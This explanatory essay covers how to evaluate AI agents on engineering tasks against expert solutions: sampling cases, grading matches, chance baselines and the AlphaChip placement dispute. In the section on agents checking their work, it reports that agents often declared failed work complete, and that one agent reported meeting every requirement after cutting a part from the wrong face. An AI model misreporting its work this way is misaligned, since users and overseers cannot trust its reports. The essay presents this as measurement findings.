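# Evaluating AI agents on engineering tasks by comparison with expert solutions

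## What it means to score an agent against expert solutions

To judge how well an AI agent does engineering work, evaluators can score it against expert solutions. They collect problems that human engineers have already solved, hide the solutions, and count how often the agent's proposals match them. Each expert solution records one engineer's choice, however, and another choice might have worked as well. *Extracting effective solutions hidden in large language models via generated comprehensive specialists* (Tomita, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to two problems in electronic device design. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with 1,214 problems from AI research papers.

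### Agents, harnesses, runs and cases

An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as code, files or simulators. Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026) adopt a shorter definition in *DUCTILE*, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An agent is built around a language model, a program that generates text piece by piece. The model takes the request as input and generates an action, such as running a simulation. Other software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then generates the next action.

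*RocketAgent* (2026) describes such an agent working on the thrust chambers of liquid-fuel rockets. The agent's first 74 cooling calculations produced no design that met the hard constraints, which are the safety or feasibility requirements a usable design must meet. The agent then narrowed its search without another message from the user and found eight designs that met them. It also noticed an inconsistency in how it had paired temperature profiles with candidate designs, corrected the pairing and repeated the calculation.

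The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds no single definition in the literature, though many authors use the term for everything that the model needs and does not itself supply. Anyone who tests an agent tests the harness and the model together, as the AI company Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The harness can make a large difference to the score. In *EngiWorld*, a test of agents on professional engineering software, Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026) moved the reference drawings for some tasks from a file into the task message. On tasks with a graphical interface, the score of one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 15.0 to 31.7 out of 100, though the model itself had not changed.

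A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one case. Two runs on the same case can end differently, because a language model picks each next piece of text by a random draw weighted by probability. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) expresses this for agents that analyse data as Q = Aᵣ(D, Ξ), where Q is the agent's final analysis, r the instructions, D the data and Ξ the random element. A includes the model, tools and settings, which stay fixed. Each run draws a new Ξ, so Q may change even when the evaluator changes nothing.

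A case is one engineering problem in an evaluation, with its documents and constraints. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues describe one in full from GKN Aerospace, a Swedish maker of jet-engine components. A neighbouring part of the engine has changed, the engine manufacturer has sent new loads, and someone must prepare them for a strength analysis of the structure behind the turbine. The agent gets a task description, the company's written procedure, the files from the previous analysis and a program for processing loads. Four things differ from the previous analysis: the file format, the units, the names of certain points in the model, and a correction factor of 1.04 on the forces in one direction. An agent that overlooked the units or the factor would produce wrong loads without triggering an error message. The acceptance criteria are that the final numbers agree with a reference result that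 a company expert had checked, and that the agent's script handles all four changes.

### From solved problems to a match rate

An evaluation against expert solutions starts with cases that a human engineer has already solved. The evaluators write a problem statement for each case that leaves out the engineer's answer, called the expert solution, and the agent works from that statement. A grader, which may be a person, a model or a program, then compares each proposal with the expert solution under a stated rule. The two match if the grader judges them to be the same, and the match rate is the share of cases with a match.

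One of the two problems Tomita and colleagues chose was that lighting panels made of organic light-emitting diodes let only about 20% of their light escape. Engineers had solved it by printing a paste of glass powder and ceramic particles on the glass and firing it into a smooth layer that scatters light. The evaluators withheld this solution and had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, write proposals as a specialist in each of 497 patent categories. Each specialist wrote ten proposals in each of five runs, for a total of nearly 25,000. The same model then rated each proposal from 1 to 10 for similarity to the published solution. The best proposal scored 9, while the best one written without the specialist roles scored 6.

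A small invented study can illustrate this kind of evaluation. The study takes five past engineering problems, removes the solutions, and has an agent make five proposals for each problem. A reviewer who knows the expert solutions finds the expert's solution among the proposals for four of the five problems. The match rate is 80%, and the study reports expert-level performance.

The 80% is the share of cases in which at least one of five proposals matched. The share of all proposals that matched could be as low as 4 in 25, or 16%.

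### Four claims that a match count has to carry

Someone who reads about the invented study could conclude that the agent can sometimes find what an expert found, that it does so about 80% of the time, that it performs as well as experts, or that a firm could use it instead of experts. These are different claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the next.

A single case is enough to show that an agent can sometimes match an expert's solution, provided that the agent did not already have the answer and the match is genuine. This claim is modest but useful, especially if close study of the case also reveals how the agent reached its solution. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (2026), which follows one engineer through 12 weeks of building software with coding agents, states the limit of such evidence: "A single case cannot establish prevalence."

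A claim about prevalence, or a rate, needs a case population, meaning all the problems about which the evaluators want to draw a conclusion. The cases have to represent that population, there must be enough of them and enough runs on each, and the result needs a margin of error. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, for language models and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The invented study reports "four out of five" without specifying five of what. The agent at GKN Aerospace passed all ten of its runs, but every run used the same load-processing case, and Pradas-Gómez and colleagues state that they have not shown that the result transfers to other tasks or companies.

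To show that an agent equals experts, a study needs engineers who attempt the same cases with the same documents and time, scored by the same grader. The invented study has only the expert solutions, which cannot stand in for a human score because the engineer who wrote each one matches it by definition, and nobody knows how often a second engineer would. The agent's four matches out of five would be impressive if competent engineers typically matched two, but below par if they matched all five. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline. According to *Buildrix* (2026), how agents compare with engineers in quality, time and cost is still an open question in building engineering.

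Showing that an agent can replace an engineer takes still more evidence. An engineer works out what the problem is, obtains the data, chooses an option, checks it and is responsible for the result. The evidence would have to come from whole jobs in actual use, with a record of what they cost and what happened when something went wrong. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, who objected to drawing the same conclusion from professional exams: "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day."

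The invented study leaves out the task of choosing among proposals without knowing the answer. Its reviewer could pick one of the five proposals only by looking at the expert solution, which a firm with an unsolved problem does not have. Tomita and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their method, which cannot filter out weak ideas and leaves that work to human experts or other tools.

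### Why evaluators use the design anyway

The most obvious reason to compare a written proposal with a known answer, rather than carry the proposal out, is that it saves expert time. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out research ideas about language technology, some from human experts and some from an AI agent. Each idea took an average of 103 hours. At $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, that comes to roughly $2,700 per idea before computing costs. Earlier studies had typically tried out only one or two AI-generated ideas. Comparing a written proposal with a known answer takes an expert a small fraction of that time, and it takes no expert time if a model does it.

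Real engineering problems are also hard to obtain, because they contain company secrets and some fall under export controls. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues list both among the limits on sending data to an outside model, and they describe engineering datasets as scarce. But a problem whose solution has appeared in a patent or a paper is available to anyone.

Engineering design problems also lack an answer key. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Engineering AGI*, give the example of designing a controller that keeps a stirred tank at the right temperature, where infinitely many controllers would satisfy the requirements. Neema, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence*, explain why this is typical of design. Engineers have tools for analysis, which works from a given design to its performance. Synthesis works from requirements back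 to a design, and many designs can satisfy the same requirements. An expert solution is a convenient substitute for an answer key, but a proposal that differs from it can still be good.

### Whether the score measures the ability

In testing, validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability that a claim is about. Bean and colleagues describe a chain that runs from a phenomenon of interest to a task that represents it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. In the hypothetical study, the phenomenon is engineering ability, the task is to write five proposals for an already solved problem, the metric is a match with the expert's solution, and the claim is expert-level performance. Any link in this chain can fail. *Expert-level* covers much that the task does not test, and the metric gives no credit for a sound solution that the expert did not choose.

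Mishra and colleagues' results show how much the metric matters. They scored AI proposals for research problems in two ways. A language model judged that the proposals solved over 70% of the problems, but under a strict rule they matched the published approach less than 19% of the time. In a separate blind comparison, 20 AI researchers chose the AI's proposal over the published one as the better answer in 73.5% of the cases where they had a preference. Reporting only matches would have made these models look weak. Tomita and colleagues found a similar gap in their second problem, electrical resistance at the contacts of a transistor. The published solution uses palladium. Proposals with platinum got 3 out of 10 for similarity, but experts who were among the paper's authors gave them 7 for their promise as a solution.

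A score can also err in the other direction, when an agent has a high match rate but would do badly at the actual work. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets out checks for whether the test covers the whole ability or only the part that is easy to measure, and whether the score predicts performance in real use. Few evaluators can answer these questions, since fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used complete real-world tasks.

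### Proposing and delivering

In engineering, the easy part to measure is usually the proposal, such as "use a palladium electrode". A delivered design has dimensions, a manufacturing process and sound calculations, and it meets its hard constraints. The experts who gave platinum a 7 also noted that it stores and transports hydrogen poorly, and they could not see how the hydrogen would reach the electrode. Only further work could settle that question, but the evaluation covered only the text.

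Si and colleagues measured how ratings of AI and human ideas changed once people carried the ideas out. Beforehand, expert reviewers rated the expected effectiveness of the AI's ideas at 6.0 out of 10 and that of the human ideas at 4.8. Afterwards, the human ideas still scored 4.8 but the AI's had dropped to 4.1, and the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the size of the drop is unlikely to hold for current agents. The more durable finding is that, in most cases, reviewers' ratings of an idea on paper correlated only weakly with the ratings of the finished project.

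Newer agents often have trouble checking their work. Gao and colleagues used programs to open and inspect the engineering files that agents produced, and the best of seven models, Claude Opus 5, scored 44.7 out of 100. Agents ended by declaring the work complete in 74% of Claude Opus 5's failed runs and 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. One agent cut a microfluidic channel from the wrong face of a part and reported that it had met every requirement. Some of the difficulty had little to do with engineering insight. On four design targets, all 28 runs failed when the task prescribed a sequence of programs and handoffs between them, but 13 of 28 succeeded when the agents could choose their own software and workflow.

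*OWE-Bench* (2026) describes the best agents as able to carry out substantial engineering projects from end to end. Its 26 tasks, which include designing structures and aircraft, allow 4 to 18 hours each, and the agents must decide for themselves what to test and when to stop. All eleven models would have scored higher on the conditions they could see while working than they did on the hidden ones. The agent in the invented study was not tested under either kind of condition, because nobody turned any of its 25 proposals into a design.

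## Choosing the cases

In the invented study, the agent matched the expert in four of five cases. Whether that result extends to other jobs depends on how the authors chose the five. If they drew them at random from a list of real jobs, 80% is a rough estimate of how often the agent would match the expert on the rest of the list. If they picked five jobs they remembered well, the figure describes only those jobs.

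### Defining, listing and drawing

A usable definition of the case population names the kind of work, the place and the period, such as every request to redesign a cooling part that one firm's engineers received between 2022 and 2025. "Engineering problems" is too vague, because nobody could decide whether a particular job belongs. The evaluators also have to decide in advance whether to include awkward jobs, such as requests that the customer withdrew.

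The evaluators then need a list of every job that fits the definition. A firm can usually compile one from its job tickets or change requests. Asking engineers for examples would skew the list toward difficult or recent jobs, which people tend to remember. Jobs missing from the records cannot enter the sample, so the list is worth checking against a second record, such as timesheets.

The simplest way to draw from the list is to number the jobs and pick with a random number generator. Every job has the same chance of selection, including the dull ones and the ones with bad paperwork. Evaluators who replace a case because its documents are messy are choosing by hand again. If a case is unusable, they can report that and give the reason.

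A random draw of a few dozen jobs may include very few of a rare but important kind. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the list of jobs into groups, called strata, and drawing at random from each. Suppose a firm lists 600 jobs, of which 180 are routine, such as resizing a familiar bracket for a new load, and 420 are not. The evaluators draw 30 from each group. The agent matches the expert in 24 of the 30 routine cases (80%) and 6 of the 30 others (20%).

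Simply adding these up gives 30 matches in 60 cases, or 50%. But half of the sample is routine, compared with only 30% of the firm's work. To correct for this, the evaluators weight each stratum's match rate by its share of the population:

0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 20% = 38%

For any number of strata, the overall match rate is p = Σ Wₕpₕ, where Wₕ is the share of the population in stratum h and pₕ is the match rate there. The separate rates are also useful, because a firm that would never give this agent its unusual jobs might still want to use it for brackets.

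### The same agent in a showcase

Now suppose that the agent's developer puts together a showcase in which 90% of the cases are routine. The agent has not changed, and neither have its match rates on each kind of case, but the overall rate nearly doubles:

0.90 × 80% + 0.10 × 20% = 74%

For this agent, each increase of ten percentage points in the share of routine work raises the match rate by six points. A bigger showcase chosen in the same way would not help, because even a thousand cases would only give a more precise estimate of 74%.

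The mix of cases also affects how surprising the invented study's result is. This agent would have matched the expert solution in at least four of five cases only about 7% of the time if the cases were drawn at random from the firm's real work, but about 61% of the time if they were drawn from the showcase. A reader who sees only "four out of five" cannot tell where the cases came from.

### Why solved problems are unusual

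An evaluation against expert solutions can only use problems that experts have solved. This excludes jobs that the engineers abandoned or that the customer cancelled when the cost became clear. Suppose engineers solved 60 of 100 problems, and an agent matches their solutions on 30 of those 60. Its 50% match rate applies only to the problems the engineers solved and doesn't measure how it would do on the other 40. Statisticians call this survivorship bias because the sample contains only cases that survived an earlier filter.

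Leaving out abandoned problems also hides a particular kind of mistake. For some of these problems, the right answer was that no design could meet the hard constraints. If every case in the evaluation has a solution, an agent that always proposes a design is not penalized for doing so. In a firm, the same habit could lead engineers to pursue a design that cannot meet the constraints.

Publication narrows the record further, since the ideas that companies patent and researchers write papers about are the ones that worked. Tomita et al. and Mishra et al. both took their cases from such published work.

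Textbook problems are cleaner still, because the author has already picked out the relevant data, stated the constraints and made sure that a known method applies. The question in a textbook version of the GKN Aerospace case would probably have pointed out the changed units and the correction factor. Prize-winning designs are unusual because juries like a striking central idea, which is easy to recognise in a list of five proposals, whereas the solution to an ordinary job may be a set of dimensions and compromises.

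Developers have practical reasons to choose cases that suit their agent, even if they don't want to mislead anyone. They need files the agent can open and a simulator already connected to it, and they prefer a field in which they can tell a good answer from a bad one. These reasons are sensible, but together they tend to make the cases easier than actual engineering work. The effect is stronger if the developers also try many cases and report only the successes.

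Evaluators can also choose cases because agents fail them. This is common in building benchmarks, since a test that every model passes cannot rank them. *Physical-Engineering's Last Exam*, for example, hardened its problems against a solver agent. If an agent solves 700 of 1,000 problems and the evaluators keep only the 300 it failed, its score on the remaining set starts at zero, although it can solve most of the original problems. A second agent of equal ability that fails a different 300 would score higher on this set only because the evaluators did not use it as the filter. Such a set can still show whether later agents improve, but its scores do not estimate how much engineering work an agent can do.

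### Google's five chip blocks

The choice of cases can matter just as much when no grader has to decide whether two designs match. In 2020, Google researchers introduced a program, later named AlphaChip, that lays out parts of computer chips, and specialists have argued about its performance ever since. AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning rather than a language model. It tries many layouts and adjusts itself to earn a higher numerical reward. Chip-design software can measure any layout, whether a person or a program made it, so nobody has to judge how closely one resembles another.

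A modern chip consists of dozens of blocks. Each block contains large components called macros, such as memories, and up to millions of small logic gates. Someone has to decide where the macros go before software places the gates and routes the wires. Bad macro positions lengthen the wires, waste power and make signals arrive late.

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020), in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to lay out chip blocks, using 20 blocks from Google's AI chips (TPUs), and tested it on five others. A production team had laid out the same five blocks by hand over several weeks. The paper compares the layouts on seven measures, all of which are better when lower. They include worst negative slack (how late the latest signal arrives), total negative slack (the sum of the delays across the block) and congestion (how overcrowded the wiring is).

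| Measure | Blocks where the learned layout was better | Blocks where the manual layout was better |
|---|---|---|
| Worst negative slack | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | none |
| Total negative slack | 1, 4 | 2, 3, 5 |
| Area | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| Power | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| Wire length | 2, 4, 5 | 1, 3 |
| Horizontal congestion | 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| Vertical congestion (block 1 tied) | 2, 3 | 4, 5 |

The learned layouts won 20 of the 35 comparisons and the manual ones 14, with one tie. Many of the differences were small. The manual layouts' lead in congestion probably mattered little, because all ten layouts stayed below the 1% level at which the paper treats a layout as unusable. The differences in total negative slack are harder to dismiss. The learned layout had 170 nanoseconds on block 2 against 98.1 for the manual one, and 141 against 97.2 on block 5. Mirhoseini and colleagues wrote in their summary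 that the program matched or beat the manual layouts in worst negative slack, area, power and wire length, but they did not mention total negative slack or congestion there.

These results depend heavily on the choice of blocks. The program beat the engineers on total negative slack on blocks 1 and 4 and lost on blocks 2, 3 and 5, so a table with only one of these groups would have shown it always winning or always losing. The paper gives no rule for selecting the five blocks. It describes them only as varied in function, with up to a few hundred macros each, and omits further details as confidential.

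The following year, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) published the same figures in *Nature*, in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, with a stronger claim. They wrote that in under six hours their method produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". This excludes the 48 hours the program spent training on other blocks. The paper does explain how the researchers chose those training blocks, which covered a range of functions, numbers of macros and degrees of crowding. That resembles stratified sampling without the random draw, but the explanation covers the training blocks, not the test blocks.

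Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, objected that Google had reported five blocks out of many more available and had not disclosed how many macros they held or how full each block was. *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, the version published in a computing journal in 2024, accused the Google team of cherry-picking. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, denied it and pointed out that the article never describes an instance. They are right that five unexplained cases do not prove cherry-picking, but nobody outside Google can rule it out. Outsiders could have done so if Google had published a list of the available blocks and drawn the five from it at random.

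Markov is not a neutral party, since he works for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software. Goldie and colleagues also say that he co-wrote one of the studies his article relies on and did not disclose it. The journal's publisher has since attached an expression of concern to the article and is investigating its content and disclosures. *Nature* also investigated the Google paper, and in 2024 it published an addendum instead of a correction.

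### A test on public designs

Researchers at the University of California, San Diego tested Google's method on public chip designs. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2025) present the second round of this work in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. Cheng and Kahng too are connected to the dispute, because they helped create RePlAce, a placement program that Google's papers reported beating.

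Researchers compared Google's layout method with layouts by human experts and with simulated annealing, an optimisation technique from the 1980s. Simulated annealing starts from a layout and makes small random changes. It keeps the improvements and sometimes accepts a change for the worse, which helps it escape dead ends, but it does this less often as the run goes on. In the first round, published in 2023, both the experts and simulated annealing did better than Google's method.

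Goldie and colleagues replied that this did not test their method. The San Diego team had skipped pre-training, in which the program learns by practising on earlier blocks. Goldie and colleagues compared this to judging a Go program that had never seen a game. The San Diego team had also used 26 processes to collect training data instead of Google's 512, used 8 graphics processors instead of 16, and stopped training too early. Its test cases used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing technology, while Google's blocks used technology below 7 nanometres, where wiring becomes congested at lower densities.

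The objection about pre-training was strong, because learning from earlier blocks was the main advantage Google had claimed. For the second round, the San Diego team used a pre-trained version that Google had released in 2024. They also trained for twice as long, raised the number of data-collecting processes to 256 and added 7-nanometre designs. They kept 8 graphics processors, citing an earlier Google paper that recommended this number.

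Cheng and colleagues laid out three open designs in each of three manufacturing technologies, for a total of nine cases. Experts from IBM, ETH Zurich and San Diego spent less than 12 hours on each design. On the two larger designs, the experts' layouts had shorter wires and less total negative slack than the pre-trained program's in all six cases. For BlackParrot, the experts' wires were 22% to 29% shorter. On the smallest design, the Ariane processor, the program's wires were shorter in two of the three cases.

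Ariane is also the only test case that Google has released. An evaluator who used only Ariane might have concluded that the program was roughly level with experts, while one who used only BlackParrot would have found it far behind. The program and the measurements were the same for both, so the difference comes from the choice of case.

The comparison with simulated annealing was less one-sided. Annealing produced shorter wires in seven of the nine cases, but the program had better total negative slack in most of them. But annealing used much less processor time. On one version of BlackParrot, it took about 900 processor-hours, while the program took about 21,500. A commercial placement tool produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases and needed under three processor-hours for the same version of BlackParrot.

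The San Diego team also trained the program from scratch nine times on a single version of Ariane. Total negative slack ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. If results on Google's blocks varied similarly, some of the differences in the 2020 table could have been reversed on another run.

The cases that Cheng and colleagues chose also have limits. Google had said that AlphaChip handled production blocks with more than 500 macros, so the team built a test case with 532 by joining four copies of Ariane. Annealing produced an estimated wire length 12% shorter than AlphaChip's on this case, but four copies of one processor may have little in common with a real block of that size. The three open designs are also a convenience sample, and nobody knows how closely they resemble the blocks of a TPU.

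### What outsiders could not check

Google's strongest evidence is a blind internal study from May 2020 that Goldie and colleagues describe. It covered 20 TPU blocks, which nobody outside the company can examine. The engineer responsible for each block ranked anonymous layouts by their final measurements, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against another, it won on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. It also produced the best layout more often than the human experts did. The study was better designed than the five-block table because it was blind and included more cases. But the paper does not identify the blocks or explain how Google selected them, and it gives no score for the comparison with humans.

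In an unpublished study that Markov co-wrote, a second group at Google used 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits and argued that a well-built version of simulated annealing outperformed the learned method. A review committee at Google found that the experiments did not support the study's claims. Outsiders cannot compare the two groups' blocks or even find out whether they overlap.

Google also reports that its engineers used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. This is good evidence that the program can produce layouts fit for manufacture, since a company has little reason to put poor designs into chips its business depends on. It is weaker evidence of the program's typical performance, because the counts include only the layouts that the engineers accepted.

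According to Cheng and colleagues, the data and code behind Google's results were still not fully available in November 2025, and no outside group had published a successful reproduction. Goldie and colleagues consider the method fully open. Google has released its code, though two functions are available only as compiled programs, and another Google team reproduced the results before the release. In *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, Google DeepMind announced the pre-trained version that the San Diego team later used, but it did not release the 20 training blocks or the five test blocks. *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* points out that without the training blocks, outsiders cannot check whether the program was trained on a circuit they use to test it.

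Both sides kept some material private. Goldie and colleagues asked the San Diego team more than ten times for the processed circuit files behind its 45-nanometre results and did not receive them. The team now says that all the code, scripts and data for the second round are public. It still reports its 12-nanometre results only in relative terms, to protect the manufacturer's confidential information.

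Both sides could therefore be right about their own cases. AlphaChip may do very well on TPU blocks after practising on similar ones, and worse than experts on designs from elsewhere. The public evidence supports the claim that it does worse than experts for the three designs tested, but further tests on open designs cannot settle how well it does on TPU blocks, which only Google can see. Google could have reduced this uncertainty without revealing its designs by publishing a list of all its blocks with their basic characteristics and letting an outside party draw the test cases at random.

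Research contests also take the choice of cases away from the competitors. Markov describes a 2023 contest in which the organisers gave every team 140 practice designs, then scored their programs on 198 unseen designs. The top six teams all used traditional optimisation without machine learning. Google did not enter. The contest penalised slow programs and did not measure signal timing, so it rewarded somewhat different qualities from those in Google's table.

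## Deciding what counts as a match

A grader has to decide whether each proposal is the same as the expert solution. Software could measure the chip layouts, but most engineering proposals are paragraphs of text, and two engineers would rarely describe the same solution in the same words. The grader therefore has to decide which differences count, and this choice can change the match rate as much as the agent's ability does.

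### The same pump at four levels

In an invented example, a laboratory instrument must dose a sterile liquid. The expert chose a peristaltic pump, in which rollers push liquid through a flexible tube by squeezing it. The expert's pump has three rollers and a silicone tube with a 6 mm bore. An agent proposes a peristaltic pump with two rollers and an 8 mm tube. It also proposes a diaphragm pump, in which a flexing membrane draws liquid into a chamber and pushes it out again.

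| Level | Expert solution | Two-roller pump | Diaphragm pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Enclose a fixed volume of liquid and push it along | Match | Match |
| Mechanism | Rollers squeeze a flexible tube | Match | Miss |
| Component | Three-roller head with a silicone tube | Miss | Miss |
| Dimensions | 6 mm bore | Miss | Miss |

An evaluator could report two matches, one match or none, and each report would be accurate at some level.

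The right level depends on why the expert's design worked. In a peristaltic pump, the liquid touches only the tube, which a technician can replace. In a diaphragm pump, it runs through a chamber and valves, so a match on principle would give the agent credit for a design that lacks the main advantage. Requiring the same bore would also be a mistake, because an 8 mm tube holds about 1.8 times as much liquid per millimetre as a 6 mm tube, so the agent's pump could deliver roughly the same flow at a little over half the speed. The mechanism is the sensible level here. For a routine job such as resizing a bracket, every competent proposal shares the expert's principle and mechanism, so only the dimensions distinguish good answers from bad ones.

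Researchers who study design use a similar ladder to measure how varied a set of ideas is. Majumder, Pal and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Assessing the Variety of a Concept Space*, describe its usual levels as physical principle, working principle, embodiment and detail. In their example, five concepts for pumping water each use a different working principle, but two share one physical principle and the other three share another. Of the ten pairs, four match on physical principle and none on working principle.

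Evaluators could give partial credit instead of choosing one level, but then they would have to choose weights. One metric that Majumder and colleagues review weights the four levels 10, 6, 3 and 1, while a later version uses 10, 5, 2 and 1. Reporting a separate match rate for each level is simpler. Even then, graders may disagree about which level a feature belongs to, since researchers often find it hard to define physical and working principles clearly.

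### Writing the rule before anyone sees an output

Even an honest reviewer who has just read the diaphragm proposal may come to feel that the expert's real idea was to push along a fixed volume, and so loosen the rule for what counts as a match. The safeguard is to write down and date the rule before the agent produces anything.

alokrm (2026), in *How to evaluate an AI agent when several answers can be correct*, advises evaluators to write the conditions for acceptance even before they write a reference answer. The guide suggests recording five things for each case: the starting facts, the required outcome, the permitted variation, the forbidden behaviour and the evidence that will decide the result. In an evaluation against expert solutions, the answer already exists. The nearest equivalent is to show the problem statement to an engineer who has not seen the solution and ask what any acceptable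 design would have to do.

For the pump, the rule might be that a proposal matches if its pump moves the liquid by squeezing a replaceable tube from outside. The number of rollers, the tube material and all dimensions may differ. "Use a positive-displacement pump" is too vague to match. A proposal that lists several kinds of pump matches only if it recommends the peristaltic one, because otherwise an agent could match by listing every kind of pump.

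Two people can then try the rule on practice cases from outside the evaluation and reword it wherever they disagree. After that, the rule should stay fixed. If the agent later proposes something the rule does not cover, the evaluators can report the match rate under both the original and amended wording.

### Matches by luck

A false match occurs when the grader accepts a proposal that does not contain the expert's solution. Loose rules make false matches common, and the number of proposals multiplies them. If each proposal has a probability *q* of matching by luck and the agent makes *k* proposals, the probability of at least one lucky match in a case is

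1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

The invented study allows five proposals per case. If each proposal has a 20% chance of a loose match by luck, all five miss 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so the case matches 67% of the time. At that rate, an agent with no insight would match at least four of the five cases 47% of the time, and a stricter rule would make that much less likely.

| Chance that one proposal matches by luck | Chance that a case matches | Chance of at least four matches in five cases |
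|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 0.04% |
| 5% | 23% | 1% |
| 20% | 67% | 47% |

These figures are for five independent proposals. If some of the proposals are similar, the five amount to fewer guesses, and a lucky match is less likely.

*TRIZ-GPT* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard a loose comparison is to interpret. The study tested language models on published problems that engineers had solved with TRIZ, a method of inventing based on patterns in patents. A program converted each proposal and each published solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored the similarity of the two lists, with 1 as the maximum. GPT-4 averaged between 0.823 and 0.829 under four styles of instruction. Scores this high don't necessarily mean the ideas matched, because the study compared only proposals and solutions for the same problem, and two texts about the same machine share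 much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ.

Chen and colleagues studied one case more closely, a robot that travels inside pipes. They gave the models the two TRIZ principles the original engineers had used. Each model wrote ten proposals per principle, and the researchers reduced these to keywords by hand. GPT-4's keywords corresponded to "flexible" and "spring-loaded" in the original solution. Both words could describe many devices that adapt to pipes of different widths. If each proposal had a 20% chance of containing such a word, at least one proposal in ten would contain one 89% of the time.

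Evaluators can estimate how many matches are due to luck by grading the agent's proposals for each case against the expert solutions to the other cases, under the same rule. Those matches cannot come from solving the right problem, so their frequency gives a baseline. In the invented study, five sets of proposals and five expert solutions make 5 real pairs and 20 mismatched ones. The grader should not know which pairs are real.

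Suppose three of the five expert solutions are so general, such as "reduce the weight", that every set of proposals matches them. The fourth solution matches only the proposals written for its case, and the fifth matches nothing. The agent scores four out of five. But when each solution is compared with the proposals written for the other four cases, 12 of the 20 pairs also match, a baseline of 60%. Only one of the agent's four matches is specific to its case.

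A permutation test expresses this comparison as a probability. Five sets of proposals can be paired with five expert solutions in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways. The p-value is the share of these pairings that produce at least as many matches as the real one. In this example, a pairing reaches four matches whenever the fourth solution is with its own proposals, which happens in 24 of the 120. The p-value is 0.20, so the result gives little reason to think the agent did better than chance. If no solution had matched another solution's proposals, only the real pairing would reach four matches, and the p-value would be 1/120, or about 0.008.

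The smallest p-value that five cases can give is 1/120, or about 0.008. With four cases the minimum is 1/24, or about 0.04, and with three it is 1/6, so a three-case study cannot reach the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The baseline works only if the cases resemble one another. Proposals for a pump will rarely match the solution to a bracket problem, even under a loose rule, so a study that mixes the two will underestimate how often proposals match by chance. Evaluators can add expert solutions from similar jobs as decoys. Even a very small p-value shows only that the agent's proposals fit their own problems better than they fit the others, which an engineer of modest ability could achieve after reading the problem statements.

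### Valid designs that miss

A rule can also be so strict that it produces false misses, where the grader rejects a proposal that would have worked as well as the expert solution. How often this happens depends on how many good solutions a problem has, and a 2013 design competition suggests there can be many.

General Electric ran a competition to design the lightest possible bracket for lifting a jet engine. Every bracket had to fit the same space, use the same bolt holes and carry four specified loads without exceeding the strength of a titanium alloy. More than 700 entries came from 320 designers. In *SimJEB*, Whalen, Beyene and Mueller (2021) cleaned up and simulated 381 of the designs. An engineer sorted them by shape into blocks, flat designs, arches, "butterflies" (which curve the opposite way from arches), beams and others.

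Every group included at least one design that was the best available for a particular trade-off between low weight and stiffness, so no shape was the single right answer. If the expert solution had been an arch, a rule that required an arch would have rejected some of the best brackets in the competition. The designers ranged widely in experience, so not all of their differences reflect disagreement among experts. Whalen and colleagues call their categories subjective, and their comparison of the best designs covered weight and stiffness but not stress.

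Agents and experts can also reach similar results by different methods. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 31 tasks from paid projects in operations research, the mathematics of planning problems such as schedules and delivery routes. For each task, a client had accepted an expert's solution. Agents built on eleven models worked from the client's original material, with five runs per task, and could ask a simulated client about missing facts. A hidden program checked whether each answer met the hard constraints and compared how well the answer and the expert's solution did on the client's objective.

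The researchers also recorded which methods appeared in the final solutions. The figures for agents are averages over the eleven models.

| Method | Agents, share of tasks | Experts, share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a general-purpose optimisation program | 78.0% | 93.5% |
| Building a solution step by step with simple rules | 29.6% | 19.4% |
| Listing candidates and comparing them | 12.3% | 3.2% |
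| Splitting the problem into smaller ones | 23.2% | 41.9% |
| Using bounds or similar limits to narrow the search | 27.3% | 45.2% |

The row on splitting alone implies that in at least 19% of tasks, on average, the expert divided the problem and the agent did not. Yet the agents' answers that met the hard constraints averaged 97% to 101% of the expert's quality, depending on the model. A rule requiring the expert's method would probably have rejected many good answers. However, Wang and colleagues report methods and quality separately, so it is unclear how good the answers were on the tasks where the methods differed.

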